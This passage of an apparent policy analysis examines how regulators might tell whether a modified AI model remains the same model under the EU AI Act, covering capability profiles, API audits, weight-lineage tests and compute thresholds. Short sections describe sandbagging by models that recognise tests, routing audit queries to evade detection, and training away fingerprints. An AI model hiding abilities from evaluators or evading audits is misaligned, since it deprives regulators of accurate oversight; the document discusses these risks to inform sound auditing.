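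M scores only 0.12 on the same test when compared with itself, so that score doesn't show that the two models are unrelated. CAPA reaches 1 only if both models put all their probability on the same options, and most models spread theirs over several. Under a law that required a CAPA of 0.9, an unmodified copy of M could count as a new model. The regulator would have to compare the changed version's score with M's score against itself, or use a simpler form of CAPA that counts only each model's chosen answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the simpler form predicts practical effects less well. For tests with free-form answers, Goel and colleagues suggest a variant that checks for exact matches, but they did not test it.

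### When the two measures disagree

Suppose M and a changed version each answer 100 four-option questions of equal difficulty. M gets only the first 50 right, and the changed version gets only the last 50 right. Their capability scores are equal, so the profile distance is zero. But they never give the same answer, and their CAPA, computed from chosen answers only, is −0.5.

CAPA can also be high when success at one level has changed greatly. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 50 of them at level 5. The changed version gives the same answers as M to the other 950, including 150 wrong ones. On the level-5 questions, it keeps M's 10 correct answers and corrects 35 of the 40 wrong ones. CAPA is 0.89, which suggests a close match, though success at level 5 has risen from 20% to 90%.

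Pacchiardi and colleagues call the choice between the measures normative, because profiles suit a rule about broad change and question-level agreement suits a rule about change in a particular field. They lean towards profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their ability to do a wide range of tasks, and covering that range question by question would take an impractically large set of benchmarks. Profiles also depend less on which benchmarks the evaluator picks, predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, and reuse tests proposed in the companion study for deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

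The case for profiles is weaker if the rule is meant to detect changes in what a model tends to do. The insecure-code fine-tunes made some models hostile without this being a loss of reasoning or comprehension. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model that recommended urgent medical care in 29.0% of cases before a fine-tune and 10.8% after it. Four capability scores could easily miss either change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of propensities (what a model is inclined to do), but leave it to later work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* has since examined how to measure them.

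Neither measure comes with a limit. The study treats the choice of limit as a policy decision that needs data on how many modified models would count as new at each possible limit. Two test runs of the same model will differ a little, so the limit has to be at least as large as that difference. Otherwise, M would count as a new model every time someone tested it.

### Predicting the change from the modification

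Testing every update is a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, quantities that describe the modification and might predict its effect. Their table shows which proxies fit which kinds of change:

| Change | Money and compute | Amount and variety of data | Other measures of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Size of the update, number of weights changed |
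| Distillation | Yes | Yes | The same, plus features of the teacher model |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge) | Yes | Yes | Strength of the unlearning |
| Pruning | Yes | Depends on the method | Strength of the pruning |
| Quantisation | No | No | Strength of the quantisation |

The Commission's guidelines already rely on a proxy, one third of the original training compute, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. But the same compute can do very different things. Low-rank adapters cost less than full fine-tuning, and it is much harder to add a skill to a model than to remove one. The study therefore proposes an experiment for each common method of modification:

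1. Choose the proxies that describe the method.
2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If the proxies predict the movement well enough, convert the limit on profile distance into a limit on the proxies.

For quantisation, the authors suggest rounding GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits and running ADeLe on each version.

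No published study appears to have carried out this protocol. The nearest is *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), which tested a 16-bit model and a roughly 5-bit copy on the same 3,000 questions and measured how well each version's confidence tracked whether its answers were right. Confidence tracked correctness best on arts questions at 16 bits but worst on them at 5 bits, while science, geography and history stayed in the same order relative to each other. The evidence is weak because it covers only one model and four subjects, but it suggests that the number of bits alone may not predict which behaviour will shift.

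### Checking a service from outside

A developer could register M and then serve a different model. An inspector with access to the machine can check the hash, but one who can only send queries, like any customer, has to infer which model is running from its answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a comparison of two samples. The inspector gives the same prompts to a trusted copy and to the service, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, the service is probably running something different. To set the cut-off for this difference, the inspector compares many pairs of samples from the trusted copy and picks a value that only 5% of the pairs exceed. In summer 2024 the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models.

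*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The inspector generates many answers locally with the registered model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025), and ranks them together with the service's answer by how likely the registered model is to produce each one. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

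Two cheaper tests examine only a single token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and record the probabilities the service reports for the first token of its reply. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, report such probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use a test that doesn't need them. They look for prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model makes one of them clearly more likely. Over 23 days they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 live services. The provider's changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

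Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random digits and strings, because each model is random in its own way. They also work out in advance how many queries an audit needs. The chance of mistaking a substitute for the real model falls exponentially with the number of queries, so

queries = (a − ln δ) / I

where δ is the acceptable error rate, and a and I come from a small pilot. I measures how much each answer reveals. With a = 0 and I = 0.5, an error rate of 1% takes 10 queries and 0.1% takes 14.

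*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with a harder case, in which a service runs the registered model with unknown settings but swaps in a cheaper model for some requests. The inspector scores how unlikely each answer is under the registered model, adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, and counts those that are still unusually unlikely.

The tests had different targets, so their results are not directly comparable. AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

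| Test | Sample from the service | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample comparison | About 10 answers to each of 25 prompts | Detects a typical distortion 77% of the time, with 5% false alarms | Gao and colleagues |
| First-token probabilities | 10 one-token answers | AUC 0.915 | Chauvin and colleagues |
| Near-tied prompts | 3 one-token answers to each of 5 prompts | AUC 0.90 | Chauvin and colleagues |
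| Random strings | Set by the pilot | Detects 30% substitution 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms | Zhang and colleagues |
| Surprising answers | 200 answers | Detects 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, with at most 6.9% false alarms | *API-TAIL* |

Most of these tests are far stricter than an identity rule should be. Both single-token tests can detect one step of fine-tuning, but neither identifies the cause of a difference. Zhang and colleagues' audit flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because the providers had quantised it differently or used different low-level software. A failed test is a reason to inspect the service, but it doesn't establish that the model is no longer the exempt one.

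Tolerating honest variation can also make substitutions harder to detect. *API-TAIL* accepted honest variation at 26 real services, but it was worst at detecting the previous release in the same model family, the substitute most like an updated exempt model. When that release supplied a tenth of the answers, the detection rate ranged from zero to 69%, depending on the host and the length of the answers. With the same allowance for honest variation, adapted versions of the two-sample and rank tests detected nothing at that rate of substitution.

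Whether a quantised copy still writes like the original depends on the degree of quantisation. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a model trained to compare texts from 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions picked out the 4-bit text more than 85% of the time but confused the other two. An 8-bit copy of M fails any hash test but might pass as M in a test of its writing.

### Unchanged weights, changed behaviour

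A system's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) has a separate class for adaptations that work only through the model's input. Pacchiardi and colleagues list several techniques that can raise performance without modifying the model: better prompts, tools, software that coordinates several copies of a model, and sampling many answers to choose the best. They also count a chatbot's model as unmodified when the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, because the memory only changes what the model reads. A model that updates its weights from use does change.

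Accidents have the same effect. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on X with altered standing instructions. They also cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. An inspector who tested either product during these problems could have concluded that the company had replaced the model.

To remedy this, the Joint Research Centre companion study would specify the prompt format, sampling settings and tools in advance and keep them the same for every model. That makes the comparison fair, but the result covers M only under those conditions. An operator could give M a search tool and twenty attempts at each problem, and the product would do things the baseline never did, even though the model still passed. If the regulator tested the finished product instead, adding a search tool could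 end the exemption.

### Who picks the questions

CAPA depends heavily on the choice of benchmark, and profiles have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The four abilities they measure come from a list of fourteen that also includes planning, social reasoning and judging one's own confidence, so a version of M that had improved only at planning could score the same as before.

A developer that wants to keep an exemption also has a reason to make the changed model look like the old one. If the test questions are public, the developer can train the new version to reproduce M's answers to them while changing the rest of its behaviour. The companion study recommends refreshing the test sets and restricting access to them. It also warns of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model that can tell when it is being tested could hide a new ability this way without changing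 its profile.

A remote provider can cheat more simply by sending the test queries it recognises to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* points out. Requests for random digits are easy to recognise, but the rank test can use ordinary-looking prompts, which makes it harder to evade. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which a weaker model, after fine-tuning, passed audits of this kind.

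### Likeness without a common origin

Two models can behave alike even if neither descends from the other. Developers can cause this deliberately through distillation, but it also happens unintentionally. Goel and colleagues found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike, even after correcting for accuracy. A CAPA limit that separates M from unrelated models today may therefore fail to separate it from later ones.

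Models with related training can be hard to tell apart even when they differ greatly in size. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two-sample test detected every swap between models of different families when it compared their text character by character, but it missed one in four swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

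## Shared ancestry and how it is tested

Models with separate origins can behave alike, so an exemption that passes from a model to its descendants needs a test that shows where a model's weights came from. Researchers have built such tests mainly to catch firms that pass off someone else's model as their own. A developer claiming an exemption has the opposite interest from those firms, because it wants the test to find a match.

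### What counts as descent

Model B descends from model A if the training or editing that produced B started from A's weights, directly or through intermediate versions. A fine-tuned, pruned or quantised copy of Model M therefore descends from M, but a model distilled from M into fresh random weights does not.

Two models are related if one descends from the other or both descend from a third. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) frame this as a statistical question of whether the two models' starting weights were independent. They treat training, including the data and its order, as a fixed procedure that converts starting weights into finished ones. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights therefore count as unrelated.

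### The trace of a random start

Before pretraining, a program fills the model's weights with random numbers. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why training doesn't erase the effect of those numbers. A network's weights can change together in a vast number of ways that leave its outputs the same, such as reordering the hidden units or rotating the internal coordinates in which layers pass information to each other. Training moves the weights only in directions that affect the model's errors, and a rotation doesn't affect them, so the finished model keeps roughly the orientation of its random start. Its descendants inherit that orientation, which differs from that of models with other random starts.

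The argument is exact only under idealised conditions, such as unlimited numerical precision and certain training algorithms. It is an approximation for AdamW, a widely used algorithm, so Zhang and Goldstein also tested it by experiment. They trained four models of 291 million parameters, using two random sets of starting weights and two datasets, one of general web text and one of mathematics. Models with the same starting weights still had clearly related weights after training on different data, while models with different starting weights showed no significant relation even when trained on the same data.

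### Turning similarity into evidence

A similarity score means little until one knows how similar unrelated models are. A test therefore has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how alike two models are.
2. Measure it on pairs known to be unrelated.
3. Measure it on the suspect pair.
4. Work out how often an unrelated pair would score at least as high.

The answer to the last step is the p-value:

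p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of unrelated pairs and k is how many of them scored at least as high as the suspect pair. With 99 unrelated pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

Few architectures have 99 independently trained models to compare, so Zhu and colleagues make copies of one of the two models and shuffle their hidden units. If the two models are unrelated, the order of their units is unrelated too, and the shuffled copies should be about as similar to the other model as the original is. If one model descends from the other, corresponding units are still in the same positions, so shuffling reduces the similarity. If the original is closer to the other model than all 99 shuffled copies are, the p-value is 0.01.

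A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models' files. If each model had five units, two unrelated models would match in order by chance one time in 120. With the thousands of units in a real layer, the chance is practically zero.

Zhu and colleagues tested this method on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The fast version gave every related pair a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer to represent. One of the descendants was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of the tokens used to train Llama 2. To check for false matches, Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data from different starting weights. At four points in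 training, the p-values from four tests ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, much as chance would produce.

The same method showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares ancestry with Llama 2 70B. The p-value for the pair was again below 10⁻³⁰⁸, while the p-values for two unrelated models of the same architecture were 0.54 and 0.57.

Zhang and Goldstein need no sample of unrelated models, because they calculate the p-value from the mathematics of random rotations. They take the two models' embedding tables and find the rotation that best lines one up with the other. They then score how closely that rotation resembles a plain reordering. The score c can reach n, the width of the table, and

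p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! is the number of possible reorderings. It corrects for the fact that the method picks the best of them all.

They tried the formula on a small Qwen model with a width of 896, after discarding its embeddings and retraining it with a different tokenizer. After 1.64 billion tokens, the score c was 94.5, too low to count as evidence because p falls below 1 only when c is above about 102. After 12 billion tokens, c was 326 and p was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The new embeddings had started from zero, but the other layers still had Qwen's orientation and caused the embeddings to align with it.

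A p-value that small rules out only a chance resemblance between models trained from separate random initializations. A mislabelled file or a software bug is a far more likely source of error.

### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. This architecture sends each token through only a few of many alternative blocks. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub in which it accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer copies a smaller model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continues training.

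The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), uses a very simple statistic. Attention, the part of each layer that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, has four main blocks of weights: query, key, value and output. For each block, the test has these steps:

1. Compute the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, which gives one number per layer.
2. Rescale the list to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
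3. If the two models differ in depth, stretch the shorter list by interpolation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two models' lists.

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The accusers had also found a 2024 Qwen copyright notice in Pangu's published code. The lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That would account for the notice, which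 is evidence about the code, not the weights. HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

Some Chinese developers objected that the standard deviation of the weights is too crude to establish that one model came from another, according to TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). They had grounds for doubt, because the paper stated no error rate and pairs within the Qwen family reached correlations of up to 0.9, though it isn't clear which of those models share weights. An ordinary significance test for a correlation is little help, because it checks only whether the correlation is above zero, and unrelated models routinely pass. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar standard deviations, so a few dozen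 layers provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests.

One of the paper's arguments is circular. Yoon and colleagues say their fingerprint is robust because it survived Pangu's training, which Huawei said used 13 trillion tokens. That follows only if Pangu came from Qwen, which is what the fingerprint is supposed to show. Their better evidence comes from models whose ancestry is documented. The curves of an Nvidia fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B were virtually identical to those of its base model, and those of a Qwen mixture-of-experts model remained very similar to those of the smaller model from which Alibaba had openly upcycled it.

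Zhang and Goldstein later compared the method with four others on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known origins:

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Related pairs found, at 1% false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient fingerprint | How the models' weights respond to inputs | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Products of weight blocks | 99.2% | 94.3% |
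| Intrinsic Fingerprint | Spread of attention weights by layer | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Rotation between embeddings | 100% | 100% |

The crude statistic did much better than its critics might have expected, which makes the accusation more credible than it was in July 2025. The dispute isn't settled, though, because an average over documented models may not hold for an unusual pair. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu Pro MoE as a model "of unclear origin".

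### Centred residual signatures

In August 2026, Thakur and Khoury published a test that gives the same result when the hidden units are shuffled. It relies on each block of a modern language model computing a correction and adding it to the block's input. They multiply the block's outgoing weights by its incoming weights to get a square table, P. Each entry of P is a sum over all the hidden units, so their order makes no difference. In the earlier two-unit network, unit A contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and unit B contributes −1 × 5 = −5, so the sum is 1 in either order. Multiplying A's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 also leaves the sum at 1.

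P can't serve as a fingerprint on its own. Training gives the diagonal of P a similar pattern in all networks of this type, so unrelated models look slightly alike. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average of the diagonal:

R = P − a × I

where a is that average and I is the table with 1 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If P has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 1), then a is 2 and R has the rows (1, 1) and (2, −1). The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' versions of R, averaged over all blocks. A suspect counts as related if it scores higher than every model known to be unrelated.

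The researchers tested the score on small language models with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories. The test set had 45 pairs, and the suspect was a descendant in 21 of them.

| Suspect model | Number | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned through a low-rank adapter | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Trained further for one pass through the data | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
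| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled from the reference model | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated or distilled model scored above 0.004, so the test made no errors. The distilled models' top token matched their teacher's only 1.4 percentage points more often than before, and they had none of its signature. Only three distilled models were tested and their imitation was weak, though closer imitation shouldn't matter much if the weights start out random.

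The results were similar for public 7-billion-parameter models. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against the base model, and Vicuna, another group's fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which was trained much further, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with Llama 2's architecture scored at most 0.0004.

The gap is very large, but with only seven unrelated models, the p-value can't fall below 1/8. A regulator that required a p-value of 1% would need 99 unrelated models of the same design. The test also requires both models' weights, and the two models must have the same number of layers and the same width.

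### Tests that use only a model's answers

A regulator may not have access to the suspect model's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. It sends the same random prompts to the suspect and its possible ancestor, then compares the first token of their answers. It excludes prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. To find out how much agreement is normal, the test also compares the suspect with control models that can't be its ancestors.

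Suppose a suspect agrees with M on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. If the true agreement rates were equal, a gap that large would appear about once in a thousand tests. M counts as the parent only if the suspect agrees with M significantly more often than with any control, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

On more than 600 public models, 90% to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the models that had a parent. On the larger of the two benchmarks, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of descendants found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of identified parents that were correct from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts revealed weaker similarities, some of which came from similar training data rather than ancestry.

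The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, about 55% of the named parents were correct on one benchmark and fewer than 10% on the other, which included specialised models for fields such as medicine and coding. Two medical models can easily agree more with each other than with general-purpose controls, even if neither descends from the other.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *TokenPrint* how strong the effect of shared data can be. They gave 32 models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens for each sentence. To compare two models on a sentence, they divided the number of tokens that appear in both lists by the number of distinct tokens across both. Two lists with 10 tokens in common would score 10/30, or 0.33. The pair's overall score is the average over all sentences.

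| Relationship | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its documented base | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

On average, models trained on the same data but sharing no weights looked more alike than a parent and its descendant. This comparison used only three pairs of each kind, but models that other organisations had trained on the same data also scored well above unrelated ones. A pair from the same lineage group outscored a pair from different groups 85.9% of the time (an AUC of 0.859). That figure doesn't measure ancestry, because the groups include models of different sizes from one developer, which need not share weights.

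Wu and colleagues also tried to identify which Qwen and Llama base models DeepSeek had used to build five of its models. The true base was among the two closest candidates every time, but was the closest only once. When they removed the true base from the list, the closest remaining candidate was another model from the base's developer in three cases and another of DeepSeek's Qwen-based models in the other two. *TokenPrint* can therefore help an inspector decide which weights to ask for, but it would be a poor basis for granting an exemption.

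Unusual knowledge shared by two models can be better evidence of common ancestry than general similarity. Zhang and Goldstein recount a 2024 dispute in which developers accused the makers of Llama3-V of copying another model, MiniCPM. The accusers asked Llama3-V to read rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones, a skill that an independently trained model was unlikely to have. This test works only when a model has an unusual trait of this kind and the accuser knows about it.

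### Deliberate disguise

Reordering a copied model's hidden units hides the copying from both a plain comparison of weights and the fast version of Zhu and colleagues' test. Their second test, designed for such cases, compares two internal signals that any such reordering should alter in the same way. It still detected a Llama 2 descendant when they replaced any one of the model's 32 feed-forward blocks with a newly trained substitute. The second test has no proven error rate, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be.

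Adding noise is a poor way to hide a model's ancestry because it ruins the model before it hides the ancestry. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings' own values to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 54% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Their alignment score was still at 99% of its maximum.

Training a model to lose its fingerprint is a more serious threat. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment on small networks, lowering the score to the threshold for unrelated models reduced performance by only 1.5%, and getting it reliably below that threshold reduced performance by 12%. Nobody knows whether the loss would be similar for a large language model. Tests that rely on answers have even less protection. Nikolić and colleagues did not study deliberate evasion, and *Stemma* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, assumes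 that nobody has altered the suspect model or its interface to evade it.

An applicant for an exemption would want to fake ancestry, but these experiments do not cover faked ancestry. One obvious method is to copy only part of M. If a developer put M's embeddings into an otherwise new model, a test that looked only at embeddings might show a match. Zhu and colleagues could detect shared parts separately in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which contains some layers from Mistral 7B and others that are new. An inspector would have to test every component, and the law would have to state how much of the model must come from M, a question that also arises for merged models.

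### What a match leaves undecided

None of the three main weight tests can distinguish a parent from a descendant or a sibling. If M is a fine-tuned version of an older base model, the developer could return to that base after the cut-off date and train a far more capable model from it. The new model would match M without descending from M. Registering the base as well wouldn't solve the problem, because the new model does descend from the base.

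Zhang and Goldstein deliberately count two models as related if they started from the same random weights, even if they have no training in common. A developer that had kept M's original random weights could therefore pretrain a completely new model from them after the cut-off date, and that model might wrongly pass the test even though it contained nothing M had learned.

Even a correct match doesn't show when a model was changed or by how much. Llemma, trained on 750 billion extra tokens, and Vicuna, a much lighter fine-tune, both had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁸ against Llama 2. Thakur and Khoury's score falls as a model moves away from its ancestor, but different kinds of change can lower it. Long training brought CodeLlama's score to 0.336, while pruning 85% of the weights brought one of their small networks to 0.58. A score of 0.5 could belong to a pruned copy that can do less than M or to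 a heavily trained successor that can do much more. Only the successor would raise doubts about the exemption, and an inspector couldn't tell from the score which of the two it was.

False matches become more likely as the register of exempt models grows. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which presents another test based on model weights, lists accidental matches in large registries among the problems that need further study. Suppose the register has 500 entries and a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs. A new model with no exempt ancestor would then match five entries on average. Asking the developer to name the parent in advance wouldn't help, because the developer could run the 500 comparisons first and name an entry that matched.

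To keep the overall risk of a wrongly granted exemption at 1%, the regulator could allow at most one false match in 50,000 comparisons. The weight tests with calculated p-values can easily meet that standard. A test calibrated on a sample of unrelated models would need 49,999 models in the sample to meet it.

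## Continued training, who does it and how much

Officials and researchers who have written rules on continued training mostly measure the amount of training instead of examining the model, because a match between two models' weights doesn't show how much training separates them. Their limits differ widely. For Model M, the highest limit for modifying an existing model is about twenty times the lowest threshold for a ban. In Europe the limit also depends on who does the training.

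### One model from first run to last

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Act presumes it poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

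The Act doesn't specify when a changed model becomes a different one. The European Commission, which enforces these duties through its AI Office, answered this question on 18 July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

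In paragraph 23, the European Commission says a model's lifecycle begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds the model's general abilities. Everything that the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, does to the model after that point belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose to read "model" broadly because developers distil, quantise and merge their models in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

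This rule has no upper limit. If M's developer resumed pretraining on another 15 trillion tokens, doubling the compute spent on M, the result would still be M. On the current text, I doubt that a run of that size would count as a new large pre-training run and therefore start a new model, because the Commission describes such a run as foundational and this one would build on foundations that M already has. However, the guidelines contain no example either way.

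A fresh run from random weights, by contrast, makes a new model even if the result behaves exactly like M.

A broad reading of what counts as the same model is the stricter one for ordinary duties. Providers must keep their documentation current and, for models with systemic risk, keep assessing the dangers for as long as the model is in use. If every retraining produced a new model, a provider could argue about which duties still applied to which version. But a broad reading is more lenient when a model is exempt, because the model keeps its exemption even after it has changed a lot.

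### A grace period that follows the model

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3) of the Act, providers of models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In paragraph 109, the European Commission adds that this covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Together with paragraph 23, this means a company with a model on sale in July 2025 could retrain it heavily in 2026 and still wait until August 2027 to comply.

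Suppose M went on sale in June 2025. Its training used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Training it on another 8.8 trillion tokens would add 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and take the total past that threshold. On a plain reading of paragraph 109, the provider could then wait until August 2027 to meet even the extra duties for systemic risk. The Commission doesn't discuss this case, and a court might not accept that reading.

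The exemption is only a postponement, so a mistake about which models it covers does limited harm. Even after it ends, providers of these older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn data where redoing past work is impossible, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such case.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, amended part of Article 111 but not the paragraph on general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published three days later, still gives August 2027 as the deadline for older models. Enforcement has begun for newer models. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

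The amended part of Article 111 contains a different identity rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to manage borders. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect is exempt unless it undergoes "significant changes" in its design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the exemption applies to a "type and model". If a company lawfully sold one unit before that date, it can keep selling others of the same type and model "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged".

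The preamble then makes full compliance depend on a "significant" change, which leaves unclear what happens after a small one. The test concerns the design and sets no compute threshold. A company that retrained the model inside its recruitment software might therefore lose the exemption for the software even though the model still counted as the same one under paragraph 23.

### One third for outsiders

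When someone other than the original provider modifies a model, the European Commission considers them the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under paragraph 63, an indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For M, that threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens.

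The Commission bases its approach on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It expects a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute to change the model enough that authorities, and companies building on the model, need new documentation. That much training also tends to involve a lot of new data, which the copyright policy and the data summary should cover. If the original model had systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

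The Commission chose a share of the original compute, not a fixed amount, because training on the same data costs more for a larger model. The formula for training compute shows what this does. If N is the number of parameters and the modification leaves it unchanged, an outsider crosses the line when

6 × N × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × N × original tokens

new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens

The model's size cancels out, so the limit is on data, and it rises with the amount the original developer used. An outsider may train M on up to 5 trillion more tokens, and the same limit applies to a model a tenth of M's size that was also trained on 15 trillion. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens reaches the limit after 500 billion more.

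Outsiders often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't reasonably find out or estimate it, paragraph 64 sets the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. M falls in the second group, so the limit drops to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 79 billion tokens, one sixty-third of what it would have been. M's developer could therefore restrict what outsiders do with M by keeping its token count secret.

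For most models, an outsider that crosses the one-third threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the outsider takes on all the risk duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

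In the guidelines, the test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only an indicator of that, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as if it were the test. In principle, an outsider who used a tiny amount of compute to make a model far more dangerous could also become a provider. The FAQ gives little sign that the Commission plans to look for such cases.

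### The same edit by two developers

Suppose M's developer and an outsider each train M on the same 6 trillion tokens in 2026, with identical settings, and end up with identical weights. Each has used 40% of M's original compute. The developer's result still counts as the old model, so the developer has until August 2027 to comply, while the outsider has a new model and must comply at once. The two files have the same hash, so an inspector could not tell them apart by testing weights or behaviour and would need records of who did the training.

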